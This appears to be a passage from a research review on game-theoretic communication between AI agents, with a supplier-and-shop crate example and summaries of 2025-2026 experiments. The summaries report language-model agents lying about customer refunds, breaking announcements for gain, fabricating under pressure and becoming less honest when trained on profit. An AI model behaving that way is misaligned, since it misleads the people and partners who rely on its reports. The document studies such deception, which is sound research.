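A software agent can undo this advantage by running many copies of itself at once. If it negotiates with all 20 shops in the same minute, it can lie to every one before the record changes. Its gain and its loss are then both 20 times as large, so sharing the record adds no deterrence. The entries in a shared record are also messages from interested parties, and a competitor's agent could file false complaints. Records linked to signed orders and signed reports would be harder to fake.

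**Replacement and retraining.** The models of Sobel, Morris and Pei all assume that the sender's type stays the same, but a supplier can replace the model behind its agent and keep the name. Suppose half of all agents are honest, and a good record has convinced the shop that this one is 95% likely to be. If there is then a 20% chance that the supplier has switched to another agent drawn at random, the shop's confidence should fall to 86%, even though nobody has lied. A supplier caught lying may also announce that it has replaced the faulty model. A supplier that had changed nothing would say the same, so the shop needs evidence, such as hardware attestation, before it believes the announcement.

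Replacing the model matters less when honesty comes from the supplier's incentives. The supplier still loses future orders if the shop stops believing its agent, whichever model it uses, so the calculation with δ applies as long as the shop holds the supplier responsible. But a new model makes the evidence about the old model's character out of date, so it makes sense for the shop's agent to keep separate records for the supplier and the model. The model's record can include evidence from every firm that uses it, because copies of a model are much more alike than two employees of the same company. However, suppliers may give their copies different instructions, so a lie by one copy is only partial evidence about the others.

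## Fourth view: agents trained to be honest say more than their interests predict

In most of the models so far, the supplier's agent sends whichever message leads to the best orders, this week or later. Pei's senders were an exception, because each false recommendation directly lowered their payoff. The fourth view is that if lying directly lowers the sender's payoff, or if training has made a model unlikely to lie, its messages can carry more information than shared interests alone would allow.

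### How a cost of lying changes the messages

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds one term to Crawford and Sobel's model. The supplier's agent makes a claim, r, about how many crates the shop needs, and pays more the further r is from the truth:

supplier: −(θ + b − a)² − k(r − θ)²

The number k sets the size of the penalty for lying. At k = 0, this is cheap talk again. At k = 1, a claim that is 10 crates too high hurts the supplier as much as an order 10 crates away from its ideal. The penalty could come from an auditor's fines, the work of faking records or a dislike of lying. For a language model, it can simply mean that training has made false statements less likely the further they are from the truth.

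Suppose the shop's agent can work out the need from the claim. The supplier's agent could get one more crate by making the claim that goes with a slightly higher need. At the margin, that crate is worth 2b to the supplier, and each crate it adds to the claim costs 2k(r − θ). In equilibrium the two balance, so claims must rise with the need at the rate

r′(θ) = b / [k(r − θ)]

The exaggeration, r − θ, is zero when the shop needs nothing and soon levels off at b/k. With a bias of 4 crates and k = 1, the reporting agent adds about 4 crates to any need above about 20. The shop's agent subtracts the exaggeration and orders exactly what the shop needs. In cheap talk, exaggeration and correction kept pushing each other up, but here they stop growing because each extra crate of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last.

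The supplier gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because if the need is 50 and its agent says "50", the shop's agent subtracts 4 as usual and orders 46.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Taken at its usual meaning, "54" is a lie that deceives nobody, whereas the true message "50" deceives the shop. Sobel points out that information can still get through despite lies if the listener fully expects them.

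The method fails near the top of the scale, because an agent that must always exaggerate runs out of higher claims to make. Kartik proves that, however large k is, the shop's agent can't learn every need exactly in any equilibrium where higher needs never bring lower claims. He focuses on equilibria in which the exaggerating agent reveals low needs exactly and makes the highest possible claim for all the others. With a bias of 4 and k = 1, it claims 100 whenever the need is above about 94.5, and the shop orders about 97.

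Even a modest aversion to lying makes a large difference. The last two columns of the table below come from solving Kartik's equations for the shop example, and the cheap talk column uses the formula given earlier.

| Bias, in crates | Variance removed by cheap talk | With k = ¼ | With k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 12 | 58% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 25 | none | 62% | 96% |

A shop whose supplier has a bias of 4 would also lose less by listening to its agent than by letting the agent place the order, whereas the opposite was true with cheap talk. Kartik finds that in this version of the model, listening can be better at any bias once k is large enough. In numerical calculations, the threshold for k is ¼.

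If the cost of lying is a real expense, such as a fine, the supplier is better off when lying costs more. At k = 1, its agent adds 4 crates and pays 16 a week (in squared crates). At k = ¼, the agent has to add 16 crates to be understood and pays 64 a week for the same order.

Gullible receivers have a similar effect. If some shops take every claim literally, an agent that exaggerates by 40 crates gets a much larger order from them than even the supplier wants. Kartik shows that a probability q of meeting such a shop acts like a lying cost of k = q/(1 − q), so one gullible shop in five corresponds to k = ¼. The percentages in the table don't apply exactly, because the claim with the lowest lying cost is now the supplier's own ideal order instead of the truth.

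The first two views are the two ends of this scale, at least when the sender always wants a bigger order. In Kartik's model, the sender can stay silent without penalty, and the receiver takes silence as the worst news. As k grows, the sender comes close to telling the exact truth, as with evidence that can't be forged. As k shrinks to zero, the sender claims the maximum whatever the truth is, so the receiver learns nothing.

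### People also say more than the theory allows

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), students at UCLA played a small version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the sender's number. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number higher than the true one by a fixed gap, which both players knew. No two people played each other more than once.

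The table gives correlations, with the prediction of the most informative equilibrium first and the actual result second.

| Gap | True number and message | Message and choice | True number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Senders revealed less as the gap grew, as the theory predicts. But at every gap above 0.5 they revealed more than equilibrium allows, which economists call over-communication. At a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information, yet the senders' messages still carried some. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases.

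Receivers didn't benefit much from this extra information. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their choices followed the true number slightly less closely than equilibrium predicts, although the difference at 1.2 was too small to be reliable. At a gap of 4, they averaged 65.8 points but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. They believed too much of what they heard, which benefited the senders. Groseclose (2021) reanalysed the experiment and found that receivers' choices shifted in the senders' favour in every version, so they did not fully correct for the bias. Cai and Wang saw no sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

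One possible explanation is that people dislike lying. Uri Gneezy tested this in 2005 with senders who knew which of two payments was better for the receiver and could lie about it. When lying gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% lied. When it gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, 17% did, and when it gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, 52% did. Other people chose between the same payments directly, with no message. They took the selfish option 66%, 42% and 90% of the time, so people were more willing to take the money than to lie for it. *Would I lie to you?* (Hurkens and Kartik, 2009) shows that these figures are consistent with just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result.

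The other explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Cai and Wang sort their players by how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed, so it announces the choice it wants the receiver to make, which is the truth plus the gap. A receiver who expects this subtracts the gap. About 75% of the players fit one of these types. Messages from such senders carry a lot of information even if none of the players dislikes lying.

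Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, compared the two explanations by having people play in teams. In the vast majority of cases where people told the truth, doing so was also their best reply to what they believed about the other side. Truthful messages alone are therefore weak evidence that people dislike lying, though this result doesn't rule it out.

### Language models as senders

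Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the role of the supplier's agent. They used the same uniform scale and squared losses as the shop example. If 1 on their scale stands for 100 crates, the biases were 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 crates. They told each model the true state, the bias and both sides' goals, and the model sent one short message. It could write anything in that message, but it couldn't explain itself or add anything later.

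One version of the instructions was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third told it that it was an advisor for whom accurate and honest communication mattered. Each model received the same 200 states under every combination of bias and instructions.

The study began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four models that reason before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The study used 39,569 calls to the models: 23,999 for the main runs, 2,999 to repeat the test on Claude Sonnet 5 with more reasoning, and 12,571 to test the effect of hints.

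Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed by dividing the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating how much the message reduces uncertainty about which bin contains the true state. A score of 1 means the message always identifies the bin, and 0 means it reveals nothing. This measure is stricter than the share of variance removed. At a bias of 4 crates, naming one of four intervals removes 84% of the variance but scores only 0.33, because most of the intervals cover several bins.

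Across the four positive biases, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, while the most informative equilibrium allows only 0.18 to 0.53. The table below comes from the first version of the paper, which covers the four older models. The last column is based on the straight line that best fits the numbers the models reported.

| Bias, in crates | Information allowed in equilibrium | Information measured | Typical report when the need is 50 |
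|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 56.1 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 58.2 |

The models gave a specific number rather than a vague range, and it was roughly the truth plus their bias, much like the reports of senders in Cai and Wang's hierarchy who expect to be believed. At a need of zero, the fitted line exceeds the truth by almost exactly the bias at every level. The gap is smaller at higher needs, partly because a report can't sensibly go above 100. The fit pools all three sets of instructions, including the one that asks for honesty, so it can't show whether each message added most of the bias or some were true and others added all of it.

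The older models differed in how they responded to the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97 over the positive biases and hardly changed as the bias grew, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.78. In a separate check, each model had to state the two sides' ideal actions. Claude answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama's high score may therefore reflect a tendency to repeat the number in its prompt.

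The older models revealed about as much when told to maximize their payoff as when told to be honest. The difference was 0.04 in one direction or 0.02 in the other, depending on how the researchers decoded the messages. But a sender that always adds 4 crates to the true number gets the same score on this measure as one that always tells the truth, as long as the decoder can learn to subtract the 4. The models could therefore have been honest under one set of instructions and dishonest under the other, and still have scored about the same.

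### An error that looked like a confirmation

The measured information depends on the decoder, the program that stands in for the receiver and estimates the state from each message. One kind of decoder turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture what the text is about. Embeddings represent quantities poorly, so this decoder couldn't recover the value of a message such as "0.0592". With this decoder, the four older models scored 0.30 on average over the positive biases.

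The equilibrium average is 0.32, so anyone who trusted this decoder might have concluded that the models were behaving as Crawford and Sobel predict. But the decoder failed the test at zero bias. There the sender has no reason to hide anything and the models simply stated the truth, yet the decoder explained only 53% of the variation in the true states, below the 80% minimum that Hasani Balyani and colleagues had set in advance. The corrected decoder reads the number in the message, which 98.4% of the older models' messages contained, and uses embeddings only when there is no number. It explained 99% of the variation and raised the average information score to 0.86.

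They also found a fault in the program that counted how many intervals a sender used. The program penalized each extra interval so heavily that it could never report more than two, even for a simulated sender that used seven perfectly. The corrected version counts them correctly.

### What happened when the models got a hint

The models may have revealed so much only because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where each one begins and ends. The table shows how often each model then named the correct interval.

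| Model | Bias of 1 crate | 4 crates | 8 crates | 12 crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41% | 45% | 20% | 21% |
| Each of the four older models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models could often calculate the cut-offs, so at least Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were able to play the equilibrium. None of the older models managed it even once. With a bias of 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more intervals than the hint specified and chose its own cut-offs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored the hint.

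In a further test, the hint overstated the number of intervals by two, and no equilibrium has that many. The reasoning models thought two to three times longer than they had with the correct number. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 then almost never named an interval from the true equilibrium, and Gemini 3.5 Flash named one in 9% to 35% of cases. So most of these models can solve for the cut-offs when given the correct number of intervals, but they don't reject a wrong number and find the right one.

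### A receiver that already knew the code

For each combination of model, bias and instructions, the decoder learned from many messages paired with the true states, then estimated the states behind the remaining messages. If a model always added 8 crates, the decoder learned to subtract 8. The shop's agent wouldn't have such examples to learn from when it met a new supplier.

This advantage also changes what was in the sender's interest. A decoder fitted this way has no average error, so the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², as in the earlier table of losses. The sender can therefore reduce its own loss only by helping the receiver. At a bias of 4 crates, its loss would be 16 squared crates if it revealed everything and 148 if it named equilibrium intervals. At a bias of 1 crate, the hint moved the reasoning models from revealing the truth to naming intervals, which increased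 their loss. A completely selfish sender that knew about the decoder would also have revealed everything, so the high scores aren't evidence that the models gave up any payoff to be honest.

The models were told only that a receiver would read the message and act, so they could not have known about the decoder. If they expected the receiver to believe them, a sender that adds x crates loses (b − x)² on the order and kx² from lying, so it does best to add b/(1 + k). Adding the full bias is then best only if k is zero, which means the sender has no aversion to lying. If they instead expected the receiver to subtract the bias, the best amount to add is 2b/(1 + k), and adding the full bias implies a k of 1. The same messages are therefore consistent with either no aversion to lying or a substantial one.

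The finding about information is better supported than any conclusion about honesty. Suppose the shop's agent knows that the supplier's bias is 12 crates, but thinks it equally likely that the supplier's agent adds all 12 or none. If it subtracts 6 from each number, it will be off by 6 every time, a squared error of 36. Believing an inflated number would give a squared error of 144. Both are much better than the 352 expected in the most informative equilibrium. A shop's agent could therefore learn a lot from one of these models, under instructions like these, without first studying the model's habits.

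The largest bias in the study was 12 crates, so even a sender that expected to be believed had no reason to exaggerate by more than 12. The study didn't test biases of 25 crates or more, where cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium and the fourth view's prediction is boldest. In the experiments by Mahmud and colleagues described earlier, senders were instructed to persuade and gained from high estimates on some facts, and several models invented facts.

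The form of the messages also matters. Nearly all of them were numbers, which carry a precise value even when inflated, whereas "demand looks healthy" can mean several things. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the same doubt about people, who may over-communicate in the laboratory because experimenters limit the language they can use. The models in the AI study were free to write sentences but hardly ever did. Commercial agents usually write sentences, which give them more ways to be vague.

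### Whether the honesty would survive being relied on

Each model in the study sent one message and never learned what the receiver did with it, whereas real suppliers see the orders. Once a shop's agent starts subtracting 4 crates, a sender that cares only about the order will add 8. A sender with a lying cost of k = 1 will add 4, and one with k = 9 will add less than 1. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two explanations by telling the models that the receiver will subtract their bias and checking whether they add more.

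Training could also make the agents less honest. These models had not learned from the payoffs of this game, but the reinforcement-learning agents studied by Condorelli and colleagues had, and they revealed less as their bias grew. If a supplier trains its agent on past negotiations and rewards it for larger orders, the training will favour whatever exaggeration the shops haven't yet learned to correct. Even without retraining, a supplier can try several models and keep the one that brings in the best orders.

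A supplier gains from retraining its agent to exaggerate more only while shops still trust the model it uses. Suppose 20 suppliers use the same model, which adds 4 crates, and shops correct all of their reports by 4. One supplier retrains its agent to add 8. The average exaggeration rises only to 4.2, so shops that judge the model as a whole barely change their correction, and that supplier gets nearly the order it wants. It saves almost 16 squared crates a week. If all 20 do the same, shops will correct by 8 and the suppliers will have gained nothing. If the exaggeration keeps growing until only the four equilibrium intervals remain, each supplier will lose 148 squared crates a week, instead of the 16 it lost when its agent was predictable. A shop can remove most of the incentive to retrain by keeping a separate record for each supplier, because it will then discount further only the reports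 of the supplier that retrained its agent.

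## Do incentives or training decide what AI agents tell each other?

Suppose the supplier's bias rises from 4 crates to 25. If shared interests decide what an agent can credibly say, its messages should go from removing 84% of the shop's uncertainty to removing none, whichever model writes them. If training decides, an agent trained to be honest should keep giving the shop useful numbers, and the choice of model should matter more than the size of the bias. The other two views apply less to a single message that nobody can check. Records that the shop can verify should be credible at either bias, and an agent that expects enough further orders should stay honest at 25 crates.

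An experimenter can separate the effects of incentives from those of training by changing the payoffs and the model one at a time. Some experiments from 2026 allow both comparisons, although in most of them agents announce what they will do instead of reporting a fact.

### The same models in six games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and announce. The agents then made public announcements one after another, after which each chose its action in private. After seeing everyone's actions, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings went into the next round's planning. The prompts told every agent to maximize its own payout. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released between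 April 2025 and February 2026.

The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | The choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home, when the bar is fun only if under half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
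| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not, when everyone suffers if nobody does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5, with a reward that depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

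Payoffs affect how reliable announcements are. In Weakest Link, an agent gains nothing by overstating its effort, because its reward doesn't rise when others put in more effort than it does. Averaged over the three models, announcements were most reliable in this game. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent gains 3.80 by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order, and it also gains when the others order the cheap one. An announcement of "cheap" is therefore neither self-committing nor self-signalling, and the models broke an average of 74% of their announcements in this game.

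But the Public Goods game gives agents the same kind of motive, since each token returns only 0.3 to the agent that contributes it. GPT broke its announcements there about a quarter as often as in the Diner's Dilemma. With identical payoffs and prompts, Llama broke 87.6% of its announcements in Public Goods and Claude broke 19.8%.

An analysis of variance on these 18 figures, which is not in the paper, attributes 35% of the variation to the game, 16% to the model and 49% to the particular combination of the two. This suggests that a trading partner who knew only the payoffs, or only the model, would forecast poorly. It doesn't show that the game matters more than the model, because the experiment had twice as many games as models.

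The averages also obscure large changes over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their payoffs stayed close to 2.00, which is what each agent gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. They broke fewer announcements because they mostly stopped saying they would order something else, not because they changed their orders.

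In Public Goods, GPT and Claude both broke nearly every announcement at first but kept more than 90% of them by the end. GPT's payoffs settled at about 5.00, so its agents were by then honestly announcing that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's payoffs rose to 6.07, which corresponds to a contribution of about two tokens per agent. Llama broke between 83% and 91% of its announcements throughout. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT got worse, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33% in the last.

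The Diner's Dilemma is weak evidence that agents are protecting a reputation, although the improvements look that way. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents in that game, both models went from falsely announcing "cheap" to truthfully announcing "expensive" within a few rounds. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but their earnings did not change.

### Planned breaks and harmless ones

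Agents often planned privately to announce one thing and do another. Such a plan preceded more than 90% of the broken announcements by GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and by Llama in El Farol, but only 4.5% of those by GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Changing course in that game can be sensible, because an agent that has just heard two others volunteer doesn't need to volunteer too.

The planning prompt may have encouraged some of this, because its separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say implied that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. Still, if the plan predicts the break, the agent can't merely have changed its mind.

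Agents can announce one action while planning another without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, Llama agents announced "expensive" and then ordered the cheap dish nearly every time. Each earned 2.99 a round, while GPT agents, which broke their announcements almost as often, earned 2.00. The Llama agents still gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible.

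In El Farol, the Llama agents kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then staying home, so saying "go" was a very reliable sign that the speaker would not be there. A single Claude agent placed among four Llamas earned an average of between 7.40 and 8.55 a round out of a possible 10, mostly by going to a nearly empty bar. GPT agents in the same position earned at most 3.30.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted broken promises by who gains. It tested nine models, mostly from 2025, on single rounds of the same six games. A win-win break helps the agent and does not hurt the group, as when one of two volunteers drops out and the other still does the job. A selfish break helps the agent at the group's expense, an altruistic break helps the group at the agent's expense, and a sabotaging break helps neither. When each type of break was possible, the models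 made win-win breaks 72.9% of the time, selfish breaks 38.4%, altruistic breaks 27.7% and sabotaging breaks 19.3%.

The models broke 56.6% of their promises, but the experimenters had chosen those promises for them. They assigned each model every possible announcement in turn, including foolish ones, and then asked what it would really do. If the announcements covered all options evenly, a model that ignored them would break half in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six, or 67% overall. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%. The lowest rate was 29.4%, for Qwen3-30B. The 56.6% figure therefore mostly shows that assigned announcements have little influence on what models do, and is weaker evidence of whether a model would make a false promise of its own.

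### When models read announcements differently

A broken announcement does harm when another agent relies on it. In *When Agents Lie*, a single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps were present from the first round and did not close. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude.

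Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that the models follow different conventions. Llama acts as if announcements were binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding and order the expensive dish anyway, so Llama pays part of their bill. The payoffs fit this explanation fairly well. They are what we would see if GPT and Claude always ordered the expensive dish and Llama, announcing first, ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

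Other figures in the paper fit less well. Shi and colleagues measured how often each side did what the other had announced. Llama agents did what Claude agents announced 55% of the time, while Claude agents did what Llama agents announced 80% of the time. If Claude was the one ignoring announcements, its figure should have been the lower one, though Llama may often have announced the expensive dish, which Claude was going to order anyway. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53, a reversal that the paper doesn't discuss.

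The gaps were much smaller in Public Goods and Weakest Link, so the losses depend on the game as well as the models. If a supplier's agent says "we will reserve 40 crates" as an opening remark and a shop's agent takes it as a promise, the shop could lose badly. But nobody could predict how much would be lost, or even which side would lose, from how either model behaves with copies of itself.

### Why aligned agents deceived most

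The result that is hardest to explain by incentives comes from a less structured experiment. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could message each other freely. The agents received their goals as a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Fully aligned agents deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. If conflicting interests cause deception, the aligned agents should have deceived least.

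Part of the answer is that competitive agents talked less and hoarded what they had. If aligned agents wrote at every opportunity and competitive ones at only half of them, the aligned agents would send a deceptive message at 29% of opportunities, against 11% for the competitive ones. Shi and colleagues do find a much wider gap per opportunity than per message. This makes the aligned agents look even worse, but it also shows that a count of deceptive messages misses agents that withhold information, such as one that knows where the last supplies are and says nothing.

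In between 61% and 93% of the rounds where agents planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive messages and only withheld information. This is close to what cheap talk theory predicts for competitors, who have little to gain from sending messages that nobody should believe.

The high figure for aligned agents is harder to explain, and it depends on what counts as deceptive. Unplanned deception was about four times as common as planned deception among aligned agents, while the ratio was reversed among competitive agents. Fabrication also rose two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement ran out of resources. Aligned agents may talk a great deal, promise help they turn out not to have, and make things up when they don't know something. If so, the 28.65% largely measures how many false messages GPT-5.4 produces under pressure when it has no motive to mislead, and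 nobody can tell how much of the competitive agents' 21.65% came from the conflict of interest. None of this explains why mixed groups scored lowest.

An experimenter needs to know what an agent knew in order to count its lies. KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), checks this. A model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would prefer not to pay something its written policy requires, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and a denial counts as a lie only if that answer was correct. Eighteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, took part in more than 18,000 conversations.

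Some models rarely made false claims and others made them in several lines of business, although all faced the same commercial pressure and none was told to lie. Since the incentives were equal, the difference must come from how developers built and trained the models. The models that lied did so even though the customer could look up the policy and might catch them.

### Agents that learn from profit

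Training can also push in the opposite direction if it rewards profit. The early evidence comes from simple learning programs that began with no language. Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues reported in 2021 that such agents learned to communicate roughly in proportion to how far their interests overlapped. Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan later trained senders that likewise conveyed less as their bias grew. These programs had never learned to be honest, so their behavior shows the effect of rewards alone.

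Language models start with tendencies of their own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of models bargain over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. In every round, both sides made an offer and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint of the two offers once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored how honest each agent was about its own reservation price, with 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, 2 for withholding information without lying, and 4 for being fully helpful.

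Without extra training, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 1.01 and 1.26 as agents that knew both prices when the other side knew only its own. This is far from the near-complete reports that Hasani Balyani and colleagues got from language models, but the incentives also differ. Once both sides want to trade, every cent one side gains on the price is a cent the other loses, so a seller has good reason to hide the lowest price it would take. Staying silent would have been enough to hide it and would have scored 2, but the models misled the other side instead.

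It isn't clear that this helped them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the better-informed side usually got less than half of the gains from trade, the opposite of what theory predicts. But one sentence in their description of the set-up swaps the labels for the two conditions, and if that sentence is correct, the better-informed side did better, as expected.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its own share of the gains and no term for honesty or deception. A model trained as the buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A model trained as the seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price ended up above the most the buyer should have paid. When one model learned both roles by bargaining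 with itself, it again became less honest as the seller and closed fewer deals than before training.

In one example from the version trained against itself, the messages stayed as bland and friendly as before training, and only the offers became more extreme. So a shop that checked only the wording of its supplier's messages could miss the change.

KnownLieBench found evidence to the contrary. Fine-tuning models for honesty reduced lying under commercial pressure, but none of the business-minded rewards it tested increased lying by more than chance variation. The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. KnownLieBench counts flat denials of a written rule that the model has just shown it understands, while the bargaining score also includes slanted claims and withheld prices. Rewarding profit might make models less candid in these ways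 well before it makes them tell plain lies. This is still a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

Besides payoffs and training, instructions also affect how often agents deceive each other. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game where agents compete while sharing a fragile environment. Agents misstated their planned attacks even without permission to lie, and did so more often when they had permission. The extra lies were mostly bluffs and diversions, and rarely attacks on a neighbour that the agent had promised to spare. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission also made agents deceive more, but they won no more often. An owner who gives an agent permission to lie may therefore make it less credible without gaining anything.

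### Talk between agents that want to coordinate

Incentives and training predict much the same thing when agents have little reason to mislead each other. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a pilot study of the stag hunt, the game in which Charness found that written messages made people cooperate far more often. Four agents, each using a different model from 2024, never cooperated when they could not communicate. When each could send one word beforehand, they cooperated 96.7% of the time. Groups of two pairs of related models went from 52.2% to 100%, and GPT-4o and o1-preview went from 0% to 100%.

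The same researchers also tested communication in a harder game, where four agents put tokens into a shared pool over ten rounds and could pay to punish each other.

| Pool multiplied by | Return to the giver per token | Contributions without and with talk | Average payoff without and with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 48%, 71% | 184.4, 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 55%, 100% | 457.9, 480.0 |

At the higher multiplier, an agent gets back exactly what it puts in, so it loses nothing by contributing and the conflict of interest disappears. Talk then produced full cooperation. At the lower multiplier, an agent loses on every token it contributes. Talk still raised contributions, but it made the agents poorer because those that signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Here the payoffs determined whether talking benefited the agents, even though it increased cooperation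 in both cases.

The stag hunt result doesn't always hold. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents with differing assigned personalities cooperated less in a single stag hunt when they could talk in ordinary language. In the prisoner's dilemma, where talking should have no effect, it raised cooperation between two agents with selfish personalities. Each personality was only a line or two of description, which was evidently enough to reverse the effect of talking.

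Talk can also change behaviour without conveying anything credible. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports 19,200 ten-round matches between small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The four games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which cooperating is the best move whatever the other side does. Without messages, agents switched moves from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When they could send a one-sentence message before each round, they switched 18.9% of the time. Messages made play reliably steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

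Messages helped least in the stag hunt, where the drop was 38.7 percentage points, compared with 45.8 in the prisoner's dilemma and 43.5 in Harmony. If they worked by revealing intentions, they should have helped most in the stag hunt, where interests overlap but the agents still have to coordinate. In Harmony, an agent doesn't need to know what the other will do. Much of the effect came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched between the two moves almost every round, whatever the payoffs, and messages stopped this. The other two models, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2, improved by only 8.3 and 14.5 points.

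The matches with messages also had more mutual cooperation and higher payoffs, so this steadiness was useful. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the prompts told agents to treat each other's messages with caution. For small models at least, a rise in cooperation after talking therefore doesn't prove that either agent believed the other, because the messages may only have made an erratic model's behavior steadier.

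### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies varies both bias and training at biases of 25 crates or more, where the two views disagree most. At that level, cheap talk should give the shop no information, but in Kartik's model even a modest aversion to lying keeps the reports useful.

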